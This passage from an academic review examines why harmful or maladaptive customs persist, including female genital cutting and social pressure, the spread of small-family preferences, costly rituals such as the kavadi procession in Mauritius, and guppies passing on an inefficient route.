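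That comparison could exaggerate the effect of social pressure. Mothers' answers about whether cutting should continue are a rough measure of what they believe, so the community's rate might partly reflect beliefs that the mothers share. Congdon Fors and colleagues therefore ran two more tests. If pressure makes people act against their opinions, cutting rates should be closer to 0 or 100 percent than the share of mothers who support cutting. A mother's opinion should also matter least where nearly everyone cuts or nearly no one does. They found both patterns when they combined the countries' data.

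By the researchers' own tally, the evidence supported social pressure as an explanation in Chad, Ivory Coast, Kenya, Mali, Nigeria and Senegal, although Ivory Coast had too few mothers for one of the tests. The results didn't fit that explanation in Benin or Ethiopia, and they were mixed in Burkina Faso, Guinea and Sierra Leone.

These tests can't identify the kind of pressure involved. A mother who dislikes cutting but lives among families that practise it may fear gossip or worry that her daughter won't find a husband. The decision may also not be hers. If her mother-in-law insists, the daughter's cutting reflects power within the family rather than the mother's conformity. Congdon Fors and colleagues acknowledge that their data don't identify who made the decision, though they cite evidence from Somalia that it is mainly the mother.

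Mothers who had moved from one region to another provide some of the best evidence that the practice is cultural. Whether they cut their daughters depended on how common cutting had been where they grew up and how common it was in their new home. These women seem to have kept some of their childhood community's values and then adjusted to their new neighbours.

### Support that survives in a small minority

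Among the Arsi Oromo, cutting takes place about a month before the wedding, when the bride is usually 17 or 18. It was once a condition of marriage, but uncut women can now marry. In 2010, mothers reported that 87 percent of their married daughters aged 35 or over had been cut, compared with 53 percent of those under 25.

In *Social clustering of preference for female genital mutilation/cutting in south-central Ethiopia*, Myers, Gurmu and colleagues (2025) asked 5,163 Arsi Oromo adults whether they would want a daughter or daughter-in-law to undergo cutting. Only 6.3 percent said yes. About 35 percent of them wanted it only for a daughter-in-law, and 13 percent only for a daughter. This fits the prediction in *Indirect questioning method reveals hidden support for female genital cutting*.

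The respondents lived in nine neighbouring areas covering about five square kilometres in total. Support for cutting ranged from 1.4 percent in one area to 12.1 percent in another, and differences in age or education didn't explain the range. To find out whether people were influencing each other, Myers and colleagues asked 2,545 of them who they chatted with, who they respected and who they could borrow money from. People with a tie to at least one supporter were more likely to be supporters themselves. This was true of all three kinds of tie, and of friends as well as relatives.

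Myers and colleagues expected marriage advice to work differently. Most respondents didn't yet have a married daughter, so they hadn't received advice that could influence them, but they might have picked advisers who shared their views. The researchers found no clear sign that respondents had done so.

Coordination and fear of punishment are poor explanations for the support that remains. Someone who cuts a daughter to fit in or to avoid punishment has to believe that other people want cutting, but 78 percent of supporters thought their neighbours would disapprove of a family that did it, and only 3 percent expected approval. Copying the majority doesn't fit either, because it would lead people away from such a rare opinion. It seems more likely that supporters picked up the view from a few particular friends and relatives, or kept it from when nearly everyone shared it.

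Coordination may still have been important in the past. A custom that depended on marriage could have passed its tipping point and collapsed, leaving a few people who valued it for other reasons. Myers and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has worked out how fast such a custom should disappear, so the theory is hard to disprove.

Myers and colleagues interviewed everyone only once, so they also can't be sure that influence caused the clustering. Supporters may have become friends because they already agreed, or two friends may have heard the same preacher. They assume that people seldom choose whom to chat with by their views on cutting, which is plausible but untested. An earlier study with indirect questions put support in this population at 22 percent in 2016. If people still hide their views, some of the clustering may arise because friends are similarly willing to be frank. Interviewing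 the same people again a few years later would show whether supporters' friends changed their minds after the friendship began.

### Milder cutting and linked customs

Families that give up infibulation, the most invasive form of cutting, may switch to a less severe one. In Somalia, where about 98 percent of women have been cut, nearly all girls cut before the 1990s underwent infibulation, known there as the "Pharaonic" form. Religious leaders then began to reject it and to support a milder form called "Sunna", which now accounts for most new cases. *A Stepping Stone Approach to Understanding Harmful Norms* (Gulesci, Jindani and colleagues, 2021) models whether such a change eventually leads people to abandon cutting altogether.

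They assume that people disapprove more strongly of choices further from their own. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a family values Pharaonic cutting at 0, Sunna at 6 and no cutting at 10, leaving aside what others think. In a village where everyone practises the Pharaonic form, neighbours impose a penalty of 5 on a family that chooses Sunna and 12 on a family that doesn't cut. No family stops cutting, because it would gain 10 and lose 12, but families switch to Sunna because they gain 6 and lose only 5.

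Once everyone practises Sunna, a family gains only 4 by stopping cutting altogether. If its neighbours now impose a penalty of 3 for stopping, it still stops, and Sunna has served as a stepping stone to ending cutting. If the penalty is 5, the village stays with Sunna. Making Sunna safer could also keep the village there. If families come to value it at 8, they gain only 2 by stopping, and even a penalty of 3 prevents it.

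Gulesci and colleagues tested the model with data from 4,130 Somali households in 141 communities. In a 2021 draft, they found signs that communities with weak penalties might eventually stop cutting. The published version, *A Stepping Stone Approach to Norm Transitions* (Gulesci, Jindani and colleagues, 2025), concludes instead that the milder form may become the new norm. Duarte, who summarised it for the Harvard Kennedy School, reports no robust evidence of a further move to no cutting. The switch to the milder form has presumably spared many girls the worst injuries. But the model implies that where the severe form was already about to be abandoned, promoting a milder one could delay or prevent the end of cutting.

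Cutting can also depend on other customs. In *Estimating Social Norm Complementarities*, La Ferrara, Lim and Viviano (2026) modelled how families in Sierra Leone and Nigeria choose among cutting, marriage before 18, both or neither. In Sierra Leone, cutting is part of a girl's initiation into the Bondo, a women's secret society, at about 12. Initiation marks her as a woman and so prepares the way for marriage. La Ferrara and colleagues estimated that families there got a large extra benefit from combining the two practices, and that social pressure was much stronger for cutting than for child marriage.

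They then used the model to project the effects of different policies over ten years. A small reduction in the appeal of cutting lowered the share of women who had been cut or married as children by about 8 percentage points. An equal reduction in the appeal of child marriage lowered it by only 3 points, and a 10% reduction in the social pressure to cut lowered it by 16. These projections depend on the assumption that Sierra Leone's 2007 ban on child marriage changed the appeal of child marriage but not of cutting. The girls affected by the ban also grew up during or after a civil war, which may have changed the appeal of both practices.

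In Nigeria, families cut girls at age three on average, long before marriage. The estimated benefit of combining cutting with child marriage was −0.09 there, compared with about 1 in Sierra Leone, although the paper's introduction describes the Nigerian benefit as small but positive. A weak link makes sense when more than a decade separates the two decisions. A campaign against child marriage in Nigeria therefore probably can't be expected to reduce cutting as well.

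### What public declarations can do

Mackie's theory has shaped many campaigns against cutting. In these campaigns, development workers spend months or years persuading families in a community to stop. When they think enough families have agreed, they hold a festival where those families publicly promise not to cut their daughters. The workers hope the remaining families will follow.

Myers and colleagues describe the record of these declarations as mixed. None of the surveys compared similar villages with and without a declaration, so they show only where one is likely to work. Declarations should work best where many mothers cut their daughters against their own wishes, as seems to happen in Chad and Senegal. Congdon Fors and colleagues argue that bringing a community together should work better there than persuading families one at a time. Among the Arsi Oromo, a declaration would achieve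 little, because most supporters of cutting already believe their neighbours are against it.

It also matters which families make the promise. In village B, suppose organisers recruit the 30 families with the highest thresholds, who are the easiest to persuade. The rate falls to 70 percent and stays there, because the next ten families will stop only if it falls below 65 percent. Suppose the organisers instead persuade 30 of the families that always cut. The rate again falls to 70 percent at first, but the families with thresholds of 95, 85 and 75 percent then stop too, which lowers it to 40 percent. The rest of the families that watch their neighbours follow, and only 20 percent of families still cut. Firm believers are harder to persuade, so organisers would have to weigh the larger effect against the extra work.

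The wording of the declaration also matters. In Somalia, a family could sincerely renounce the Pharaonic form of cutting and go on practising the milder Sunna form. A declaration that didn't also rule out Sunna might help establish it instead of ending cutting.

Myers and colleagues suggest changing parents' incentives where neighbours have less influence. About 97 percent of their respondents wanted a daughter to go to college, though few girls there get the chance. Gibson and colleagues found that grooms' families paid more for brides who had been to school, especially those with at least four years of education. Schooling might therefore replace cutting as parents' way of securing good marriages for their daughters. Myers and colleagues also mention television dramas as a cheaper way to change people's minds.

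Organisers need a reliable way to tell whether these efforts have worked. Families that have publicly promised to stop cutting, or that live under a ban, have a new reason to lie if they continue. If researchers only ask parents, cutting could appear to have ended in a village where it continues in secret. The henna method avoids this problem, but only where families still paint their daughters' feet and haven't learned what the photographs are for.

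## Population records on small families

The preference for small families has spread much further than any custom that injures people. Women around the world had about five children on average in the 1960s and have about 2.3 now, according to *Parental Education and Children Ever Born Among Women in Bangladesh*. In Bangladesh, the average fell quickly, from 6.3 in 1975 to 2.3 in 2011, a decline that *Geographic disparities and determinants of fertility outcomes in Bangladesh* attributes largely to the country's family planning programme.

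Part of this fall does not reduce fitness. A couple needs six births to have three surviving children where half of all children die young, but only three where all survive. But Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, note that more than half the world's population lived in countries where couples had too few children to replace themselves, and that the lowest birth rates on record coincide with unprecedented wealth. Many of these couples could have raised more children, which makes the preference for few children the most widespread candidate for a maladaptive trait.

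Unlike female genital cutting, having a small family often leaves the people who choose it better off, with more money and time. Some explanations of harmful customs therefore do not apply. The consequences of having one child are not hidden or delayed, and in most countries nobody has to threaten couples to make them stop at two. Warning people that they will have fewer descendants would probably change few minds.

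### Learning from parents and from other adults

In 1984, Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd proposed that a preference for small families can spread because children learn from people other than their parents. If children learned how many children to want only from their parents, a couple with six children would pass their preference on to six people, and a couple with one child to only one. The preference for small families would become rarer each generation, much as natural selection removes a gene that lowers fertility. But a teacher can influence hundreds of pupils even if she has no children of her own.

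Competition to become a teacher, manager or politician is fierce, and people who put off marriage and children to study and build a career have an advantage. Others then imitate them because they are successful and respected. Richerson and Boyd describe this sequence in their 2004 book *Not by Genes Alone*, which the blog post *Hail Richerson & Boyd* quotes at length. They also describe an experiment in which people heard an expert's opinion on student activism before giving their own. Participants moved towards the opinion of an expert on the Ming dynasty as readily as towards that of an expert on activism. If people copy those they admire this indiscriminately, they may copy a professor's family size as well as her love of books.

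Colleran (2016), in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, summarises the 1984 model as a competition between becoming a biological parent and becoming a "cultural parent", someone who passes their ways on to other people's children. A behaviour that lowers fertility can spread if it makes people even slightly more likely to become cultural parents.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all adults want small families and have two children each, while the other half have four. Only a third of children then have parents who want small families, so if every child copied its parents, the share who want them would fall from 50 to 33 percent in one generation. Now suppose that people who want small families are three times as likely to reach admired positions. They then hold 75 percent of these positions, so 75 percent of the children who copy admired adults will want small families.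 If 60 percent of children copy admired adults and the rest copy their parents, the share who want small families rises to 58 percent.

This preference can spread from a handful of people, unlike a custom that depends on conformity. With these numbers, it grows from almost nothing if more than 20 percent of children copy admired adults, and eventually takes over if at least 60 percent do. Between those thresholds, the population settles at a mixture, such as half and half at 40 percent.

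If people who wanted small families were no more likely than others to reach admired positions, only half of the children who copied adults in those positions would want small families, and the preference would become less common as long as any children copied their parents.

Richerson and Boyd point to the Amish and the Hutterites, religious communities in North America that are fairly wealthy but still have large families. They argue that these communities' customs block the cultural changes that lower birth rates elsewhere. The case is suggestive, but these communities also hold different beliefs about family life from their neighbours, so it doesn't isolate the effect of whom children copy.

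### Would children evolve to copy other adults?

If children who copy other adults pick up habits that lower their fitness, natural selection should favour children who copy their parents instead. Sano and Takezawa (2025) tested this with a computer simulation. Each of 1,000 simulated people had one of two traits, or one of five in other runs, and only one trait was useful in the current environment. People inherited a probability of copying a randomly chosen adult instead of their parent. The environment sometimes changed, making a different trait useful.

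After 5,000 generations, the inherited probability was usually well below one half. When the useful trait doubled a person's fitness, the probability was at most 24 percent in every case but one. The exception was 71 percent, in a case with only two traits and a 50 percent chance that the environment would change in each generation. Right after a change, people with the formerly useful trait have the most children, so a child's parent is a worse guide than a random adult. When the useful trait raised fitness by only 10 percent, the probability reached 47 percent, partly because selection was too weak to counteract random mutation.

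Sano and Takezawa then fixed how often children copied other adults and kept the environment constant. At the rates that had evolved, harmful traits never made up more than about 20 percent of the population. Making a harmful trait 5 percent more likely to be copied changed little, but making it twice as likely sometimes let it take over. In one case, a trait that lowered fitness only slightly reached 89 percent when children copied other adults 30 percent of the time.

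For a harmful trait to spread, people must therefore not only learn from other adults but also find the trait unusually attractive to copy. In Richerson and Boyd's account, prestige makes it attractive. The size of the handicap also matters. By the arithmetic of the earlier example, a rare trait that halves the number of children and is copied twice as readily can spread only if more than a third of children copy other adults. When selection was that strong, the simulated people evolved to copy other adults that often only in the one exceptional case.

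Modern children may copy adults other than their parents more than natural selection would favour, because schools expose them to unrelated adults for years, whatever tendency they inherited. The simulation also left out people who learn for themselves. An earlier model by McElreath and Strimling included them, and a tendency to copy other adults evolved even when the environment changed less often, because children could benefit from what those adults had worked out.

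### Fewer children, better placed

A rival explanation is that parents have fewer children so that each is better equipped to succeed. Mace points out in *When not to have another baby* that having as many births as possible isn't the same as maximising reproductive success. Parents who have six children but can't afford to set them up will have six grandchildren if each child has only one, while parents who raise two children well will have eight if each has four.

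In one version of this explanation, having a small family leads to more descendants in the long run, so it isn't maladaptive. In another, proposed by the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan, people evolved to strive for wealth and status because these used to lead to more surviving children. People still strive for wealth and status, and limit their families to help their children compete, although almost all children now survive and nearly everyone can afford to have children.

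Goodman and colleagues used Swedish records to check whether the descendants ever appear. They started with 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital between 1915 and 1929, and used national registers to trace their descendants up to 2009. They also knew the social position of the original group's parents and how many children those parents had.

The children of small families did better socially. Those from families of one or two children had school marks a third of a standard deviation higher than those from families of seven or more, enough to move an average pupil from the middle of a class of 100 to about 37th place. They were also more likely to go to university and had higher incomes. The benefits were greatest in families that already had high social status, perhaps because richer families could pay for extras, while poorer ones relied on state schooling however many children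 they had. Some of the advantage lasted until the parents' great-grandchildren, though it faded. Family size explained 2 percent of the variation in education among the children and 0.3 percent among the great-grandchildren.

This success didn't bring more descendants. The grandchildren of small families were no more likely to survive to 16 or to marry by 40, and they didn't have more children. Goodman and colleagues also estimated the long-term fitness of the people born in Uppsala by adding up the children that each living descendant could still expect to have, giving less weight to more distant descendants. This estimate rose in a straight line with the number of children a person had. If a moderate number of children were best for long-term fitness, the estimate should have peaked there, but it didn't even flatten. These people had 1.7 children on average, far below the number that would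 have maximised their fitness.

Couples with many children may have been healthier or keener on family life than others, which could hide some of the disadvantage of a large family. That hidden disadvantage would have to be very large to turn a straight line into a peak near two children. A more serious gap is that small, wealthy families might do best in a catastrophe, when poorer families can't feed their children. Sweden's records are a poor test of this idea because the country stayed out of both world wars and built a strong welfare state. But Colleran adds that researchers who modelled such crises found it extremely difficult to create conditions in which small families did better. As of 2016, she knew of no evidence that small families made up their losses later.

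The Swedish results count against the claim that small families are adaptive, but they fit Kaplan's version well. They fit Richerson and Boyd's account less well. People born to parents of high social position started families later than people from poorer homes, at an average age of 27.2 rather than 25.8, but they ended up with slightly more children, largely because many men from poorer homes had none. Copying their family size would therefore not have led anyone to have fewer children. This doesn't rule out copying, since Swedish birth rates had been falling before these people grew up, and admired families of an earlier generation may have been the first to have fewer children.

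### Fewer relatives to talk to

Relatives have a genetic interest in each other's children, while friends and colleagues don't. *Influences on Communication about Reproduction* (Newson, Postmes and colleagues, 2006) argues that relatives therefore encourage childbearing slightly more than other people do. When people move away for work or school, less of their social contact is with relatives, so they hear less of this encouragement. Each generation then passes on a slightly weaker wish for children. Paul Turke had suggested in 1989 that what people lose is practical help with childcare.

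Newson and colleagues tested whether relatives and friends give different advice about having children. They asked 379 women to imagine being Barbara, an older woman, and being asked by Nicola, a younger woman, whether she should have a baby. In some versions Nicola was Barbara's daughter, and in others she was a friend. The women wrote Barbara's reply and then gave their own opinion.

The women's replies did not clearly differ between those who imagined being Nicola's mother and those who imagined being her friend. But when Nicola's husband was dying and she would have to raise the child alone, the odds that a woman's own opinion favoured pregnancy were about a quarter as high for the mothers as for the friends. When Nicola was happily married, the odds were about twice as high for the mothers, but this difference could easily have been chance. Newson and colleagues had predicted that mothers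 would encourage pregnancy in good circumstances and discourage it in bad ones, so only the second prediction has much support. Social norms had a far stronger effect than kinship. The odds of a clear "yes" were about a tenth as high for a single woman who wanted a child without a father as for the woman about to be widowed.

Newson and colleagues reply that a weak bias can have large effects because it accumulates. Their model shows this in principle, but birth rates in Bangladesh fell by almost two-thirds in 36 years, little more than a generation. A weak bias could cause such a fast decline only if norms shifted with each round of conversation instead of once a generation.

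Better evidence comes from Britain, where Mathews and Sear found that, at every age, women with more relatives in their close social network were more likely to have a first child. Relatives may encourage these women to have children or offer to babysit. Women who hope to have children soon may also stay closer to their families.

### Educated neighbours in rural Poland

The explanations are hard to separate because they all predict that birth rates fall as countries become richer and better educated. They differ on the points in this table.

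| Explanation | Later descendants of small families | Women with little schooling who have educated neighbours | Relatives among a woman's close contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying admired adults | Fewer | Have fewer children | Share need not change |
| Investing in quality to gain descendants | More in the end | Have fewer children only if their own costs or prospects change | Share need not change |
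| Investing in quality to gain status | Fewer | Have fewer children only if their own costs or prospects change | Share need not change |
| Less contact with relatives | Fewer | Have fewer children if they see less of their relatives | Smaller share |

Swedish registers provide evidence only about descendants. For the other two points, *Community-level education accelerates the cultural evolution of fertility decline* (Colleran, Jasienska and colleagues, 2014) reports interviews with 1,995 women in 21 villages and one town in rural Poland. The communities were close together and shared a religion and a similar standard of living. Women aged 45 or over had 3.8 children on average, well above the national figure, but families were getting smaller.

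Colleran and colleagues found that women had fewer children if they were more educated or lived in a more educated community. An increase of one standard deviation in a woman's own education was associated with 13 percent fewer children. An increase of one standard deviation in her community's average education was associated with 18 percent fewer, regardless of her own schooling. They estimated that a woman would have 3.25 children in the least educated community and 1.64 in the most educated. Women without higher education accounted for the difference between communities.

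This is what one would expect if women copied educated neighbours. Highly educated women did not cut back most where their neighbours were also educated, as they should have if parents were competing to give their children the best start. Women in educated communities had better-educated close contacts, but the share of relatives among those contacts was not smaller, as the kin explanation requires it to be.

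Educated communities may still differ from others in ways nobody measured. Good schools nearby, for example, could lead every parent to spend more on each child. Colleran and colleagues allowed for wealth, farming, population density and dependence on markets, which makes such differences less likely to explain the whole pattern. They also can't tell whether the less educated women were copying prestigious people, following the majority or imitating neighbours at random. They cite a 2013 comparison by Shenk and colleagues whose title reports stronger support for economic models.

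More than one explanation may be right. *Fertility Dynamics and Life History Tactics Vary by Socioeconomic Position*, a study of Chilean women, treats falling child mortality, investment in children and cultural transmission as complementary. Colleran suggests that different causes may start the decline in birth rates, spread it and sustain it. The first couples to limit their families may have been responding to the cost of schooling, and others may then have copied them. She describes a model by Ihara and Feldman in which parents teach their children to value education, and the children pick up a preference for small families from their teachers. Parents could help spread that preference this way even if they want many grandchildren.

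### Whether large families will return

People who want many children still have more of them, so the preference for small families can last only if children from large families keep adopting it. Colleran reports that Kolk and colleagues modelled this process. In their model, large families eventually became the norm again when parents reliably passed on their preferences. Small families lasted only if new ways of life that favoured them kept appearing, so that children often wanted something different from their parents.

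In the Uppsala records, people with at least six siblings had hardly more children than people with one sibling or none, partly because more of them died young. Family size there evidently carried over only weakly from one generation to the next.

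## Field studies of costly religious rituals

Having a small family lowers people's reproductive fitness but often makes their lives easier. A painful ritual makes life harder for a while, but it may earn participants enough trust to make up for the suffering.

At the festival of Thaipusam, Tamil Hindus in Mauritius carry portable altars called kavadi to honour the god Murugan. *Estimated costs and benefits of participation in an extreme ritual in Mauritius* (Kundtová Klocová, Kundt and colleagues, 2025) reports that devotees fast and pray for ten days, then walk for hours with an altar that often weighs more than 50 kilograms. Some pull the altar with hooks through their skin. Many push spikes or rods through their flesh, and a few cover almost their whole bodies with piercings. Some children carry a small kavadi or have a piercing from the age of seven or eight.

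A religious ritual could leave participants better off if neighbours are more willing to help people who have gone through it. It could also work as a costly signal if it is worthwhile for committed members but not for cheats.

### Strict rules in American communes

In *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, Sosis and Bressler (2003) looked for such a benefit in the records of 83 nineteenth-century American communes. A commune fails if too many members eat without working, so its survival is a rough measure of cooperation. They counted the constraints and rituals each commune imposed on its members, such as bans on alcohol or contact with outsiders. Religious communes with more of these requirements lasted longer, but the number of requirements didn't predict survival among secular communes.

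The difference may arise because religious demands are harder to discredit. The sociologists Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge argued that members of religious communes expect their main reward after death, while members of secular ones expect a better life now. If a secular commune bans coffee and life without it is no better, members have little reason to stay.

Shaver and colleagues (2018), in *Costs do not Explain Trust among Secular Groups*, studied 11 secular groups, including four American student fraternities that demand a lot of their members. Differences in cost didn't explain differences in trust among the fraternities. Shaver and colleagues suggest that secular groups lack repeated rituals tied to supernatural beliefs. But with only four fraternities to compare, the researchers could have detected only a very strong relationship between cost and trust.

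The commune records have problems of their own. A simple count of rules gives a ban on coffee the same weight as lifelong celibacy. A commune that lasted 80 years also had more time to add rules, and to leave records of them, than one that collapsed after two. Strict communes may have differed from lax ones in other ways, such as owning better land or recruiting immigrants who shared a language and had nowhere else to go.

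*Where Have All the Communes Gone?* (Bader, Mencken and Parker, 2006) followed 454 American communes from 1995 to 2000. About 86 percent of the religious communes survived, compared with 78 percent of the others. This advantage was no longer statistically significant after the researchers controlled for size, age, land ownership and several other factors. Larger and older communes did better, as did those that owned their land.

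Bader and colleagues overstate their case when they conclude that earlier researchers had almost always been wrong about religion. Missing data reduced the sample to 233 communes for the final analysis. By their figures, religious communes had about 1.8 times the odds of survival of other communes before the adjustments and about 1.5 times afterwards. In a sample of that size, such a difference could be either real or due to chance.

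Their study is a weak test of strictness, because a joining fee is a mild demand and the directory they used left out monasteries and Hutterite colonies, which are probably among the strictest communities in the country. About 88 percent of communes that charged a fee survived, compared with 83 percent of those that didn't, and sharing income made almost no difference. Neither result was statistically significant.

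Even if strict rules keep communes going, the members may not benefit. A woman who had handed over her savings and given up the chance to have children might stay mainly because she had nothing to go back to.

### Giving after a piercing ritual

*Extreme Rituals Promote Prosociality* (Xygalatas et al., 2013) compared a session of singing and collective prayer with the kavadi procession, both held during Thaipusam in Mauritius. The researchers paid people for taking part in the study, then let them donate some of the money anonymously to the temple. Both those who had performed the kavadi ritual and those who had only watched gave more than those who had prayed. People at the procession also identified more with Mauritians in general and less exclusively with their own religious group.

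The comparison with prayer is useful because prayer was a less demanding ritual that people could actually have joined instead. But people chose which event to join, and someone willing to put a skewer through his cheeks for Murugan may already have been more willing to give money to Murugan's temple. That possibility is consistent with signalling theory, in which the ritual reveals existing commitment, but it weakens the case that pain makes people generous.

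The onlookers' generosity is harder to explain as signalling, since they hadn't proved anything about themselves. Many may have been relatives of the performers and just as devout. The occasion may also have moved them. *Collective ritual and social support networks in rural South India* (2018), by the anthropologist Eleanor Power, describes a common theory that people come to feel like kin when they move in time together and share pain and euphoria. If so, a ritual could increase cooperation without revealing who was committed beforehand.

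### Help from neighbours

In a 2017 study of two villages in the south Indian state of Tamil Nadu, Power examined whether devotees get anything back for what they give to a temple. She asked villagers who they could turn to for various kinds of help and compared the answers with people's religious activities. Villagers who worshipped regularly, or who performed more demanding public rituals, were more likely to have supportive relationships. Kundtová Klocová and colleagues cite similar findings from Tibet and the United States.

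This is some of the best evidence that devotion benefits people, because a loan or an afternoon of childcare has practical value. But in Mauritius, people may expect community leaders to lead the procession. If the same is true in Indian villages, some people there may perform rituals because they are already well connected, rather than gaining connections through the rituals. Interviewing people before and after their first ordeal would show whether they received more help afterward.

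A ritual may also bring support without much pain. Asatsa, Ringen and colleagues (2025), in *Mourning ritual participation, subjective well-being and prosocial behaviour among the Luhya people*, surveyed 261 people in western Kenya who had lost a family member or someone else close to them in the past year. Respondents said whether they had taken part in each of 22 mourning rituals, watched it closely or done neither. They also rated their wellbeing and how often they helped others.

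People who scored one standard deviation higher on participation scored about 0.23 standard deviations higher on helpfulness, with an uncertainty range from almost zero to 0.46. The researchers estimate that better wellbeing accounts for roughly a third of this link. They adjusted for age, sex, education, occupation and clan, but couldn't rule out other differences. Sociable people, for example, may go to more funerals and also help more. The helpfulness scores are also self-reported, which makes them weaker evidence than money given away in secret.

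In interviews, some mourners described the comfort of telling stories around a fire every night. Others objected to particular customs. The Luhya traditionally bury a childless woman outside the family compound, and they keep the children of someone who died by suicide away from the funeral. The nightly fire could presumably bring people together without either custom. A harmful custom may therefore survive because it is part of a set of rituals that people value as a whole, and a study that adds up all 22 rituals can't show which ones are beneficial.

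### Who finds the ordeal worthwhile

A ritual works as a signal of commitment only if something deters people who would fake commitment from performing it. The anthropologist Richard Sosis proposed in 2003 that committed members find a ritual less of a burden because they have grown up with it. Kundtová Klocová and colleagues offer another explanation, that believers expect more from the ritual. Everyone can see that performing it may earn them their neighbours' trust, but only believers also expect the god to heal them or rescue their business.

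They tested both ideas in a preregistered study of 369 adults in Mauritius. Some were Tamil Hindus, and the others were mostly Christians of African descent, who rarely take part in the kavadi ritual. The researchers randomly assigned each person to imagine either performing the ritual or hiking with a heavy backpack. The hike let them check whether the Tamil Hindus and the others simply differed in how they judged hard physical effort.

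The results on pain and expense were mixed. The researchers estimated that 77 percent of Tamils would say the ritual hurt only a little or not at all, compared with 41 percent of Christians. This fits Sosis's idea, but Tamils think that showing pain is a sign of insincerity, so they may have been reluctant to admit that it hurt. But more Tamils expected to spend over 4,000 rupees, about 76 percent compared with 54 percent of Christians.

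Tamils consistently expected greater benefits and named more of them, most prominently feeling close to God and being pure. When asked whether the ritual would help with money troubles, Tamils most often answered "certainly" and Christians "quite likely". The differences between the groups were much smaller, or disappeared, when people imagined the hike.

If a ritual separates believers from cheats because only believers expect miracles, it may leave the believers worse off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ordeal does 12 units of harm to anyone who undergoes it and earns them help from neighbours worth 10. A cheat would lose 2, so he stays away. A believer who also expects healing worth 5 thinks he will gain 3, so he takes part. If the healing never comes, he loses 2. If the neighbours' help were worth 14, the believer would gain 2 even without healing, but so would a cheat, and the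 ordeal would no longer keep cheats away.

The believer avoids this loss if the ordeal is really less of a burden for him or gives him a benefit that a cheat wouldn't get. Feeling close to God may be one such benefit, and it counts towards wellbeing whether or not anyone recovers from an illness.

In both groups, the most common answer was that a more intense performance wouldn't make the benefits any more likely. This contradicts one prediction of the idea that people suffer to obtain more from the god, which is that they should expect greater suffering to bring greater rewards. Kundtová Klocová and colleagues suggest that too extreme a performance may look insincere, which would also limit how far such rituals can escalate.

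The main comparison also doesn't quite fit the theory. The person most likely to exploit a Tamil community is a Tamil who doesn't care about it. He knows how demanding it is to carry a kavadi and how to behave while carrying one, so a Christian who finds the ritual strange is a poor substitute for him.

### Persuading the onlookers

Henrich proposed a different explanation in 2009. People can easily profess beliefs they don't hold, so a sensible learner pays attention to what they do. Someone who eats a strange mushroom is more convincing than someone who only says it is safe. Henrich called such acts credibility-enhancing displays. A boy who watches his father walk for hours with hooks in his back may conclude that Murugan is real, because his father would be unlikely to do this for a god he doubted.

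In signalling theory, onlookers learn that the performer is committed and treat him better as a result. In Henrich's account, they become more likely to share his belief, and he may gain nothing. A martyr, for example, can win converts without living to benefit from them. If the converts then perform the ritual themselves, they convince the next generation. A costly belief can therefore persist even if it benefits neither the people who hold it nor their group. The display has the same effect as the prestige boost in the models of copying, but this effect needn't fade when the practice becomes common, because there are always children who are still undecided.

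Henrich's account can also explain why strict religious communes lasted. Members who saw each other make sacrifices every day would have found it easier to keep believing. It is less clear why sacrifice wouldn't have the same effect in a secular commune, where people who give up their property also show that they mean what they say.

An experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers would randomly split newcomers to a religion into two groups, one that watches a devotee pray and one that watches the same devotee go through an ordeal. Later, they would ask both groups whether they would lend the devotee money and how strongly they believed in the god. If the ordeal raised only trust in the devotee, that would support the signalling explanation. If it strengthened the newcomers' own belief, even when the devotee was a stranger they would never meet again, that would support Henrich's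 explanation. An ordeal could also have both effects.

The evidence so far is mixed. Kundtová Klocová and colleagues mention an earlier finding that Christians in Mauritius trust Hindus who show signs of having taken part in rituals more than Hindus who don't. These Christians evidently trusted the participants more without adopting their beliefs, as signalling theory predicts. However, adults who already have a religion are not the people most likely to convert.

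*The effects of extreme rituals on moral behavior* (Mitkidis et al., 2017) fits Henrich's account somewhat better. It measured honesty with a die-rolling task. In such tasks, people typically roll in private and earn more for reporting certain numbers, so a group that reports those numbers too often must include some liars. Extreme rituals made onlookers more honest but had no such effect on performers. If performing were a reliable signal of good character, one might expect performers to be at least as honest as anyone else. But Henrich's account requires that the onlookers' faith grow, and the result doesn't show that it did.

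### Short studies and lasting costs

*Effects of extreme ritual practices on psychophysiological well-being*, another study by Xygalatas and colleagues, found that people with health problems or low social status sought more painful forms of the kavadi ritual. The researchers suggest that the ordeal may improve quality of life, perhaps through the brain's response to pain or through support from other people. But people who make a vow when they are very ill often feel better a few months later even without a ritual. To show that the ritual helped, researchers would need to compare participants with equally ill people who didn't take part.

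The burden of a ritual also depends on people's means. A field study described by LEVYNA, a Czech research group that studies religion, found that social status affected how people showed their commitment in the kavadi ritual. Kundtová Klocová and colleagues note that people of higher status often choose less intense forms. A rich man may be able to show his devotion partly with money, while a poor man may have little to offer except pain. Even if both earned the same trust, the ritual could leave one better off and the other worse off.

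None of these studies followed people long enough to compare harms and benefits over a lifetime. Xygalatas and colleagues measured donations at the festival itself, and the Luhya survey covered a single year of mourning. This may not matter much for most kavadi performers, because piercings usually heal and people don't have to take part every year. A few years of extra help from neighbours could plausibly outweigh a day of pain and a few thousand rupees. The lack of long-term data matters far more for someone who joins a celibate commune at 20, because the friendship and security may be obvious by 25, long before the lack of children may start to hurt at around 50.

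Researchers would also have to find the people who left, fell ill or died, because a survey of current members counts mainly those who benefited. The ideal study would start with a temple that had more volunteers than places and chose among them by lot. Everyone in the draw would have been willing to suffer, so any later difference between winners and losers in health, debts or help from neighbours would be due to the ritual or to winning the place.

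## Experiments with animals and people

Researchers are unlikely to randomly assign who goes through a painful ritual and then follow everyone for decades. But in a shorter experiment, they can invent a practice, set how much harm it does, and decide who sees it first. This avoids disputes about whether the practice is harmful or whether the people who adopted it were different to begin with.

### Guppies on the long route

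Laland and Williams (1998), in *Social transmission of maladaptive information in the guppy*, trained small groups of guppies to swim to a feeder. Some groups learned a short route and others a longer one that used more energy. The researchers then replaced one trained fish a day with an untrained one until no trained fish were left. Three days later, the fish in the long-route groups still often took the long route, even though the short one was open and they had never been trained.

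Untrained guppies that foraged alone took up the short route significantly faster than guppies that had joined a long-route group, so joining such a group delayed their finding the better option. The two kinds of group differed only in what their founders had learned, so the newcomers must have picked up the habit from other fish.

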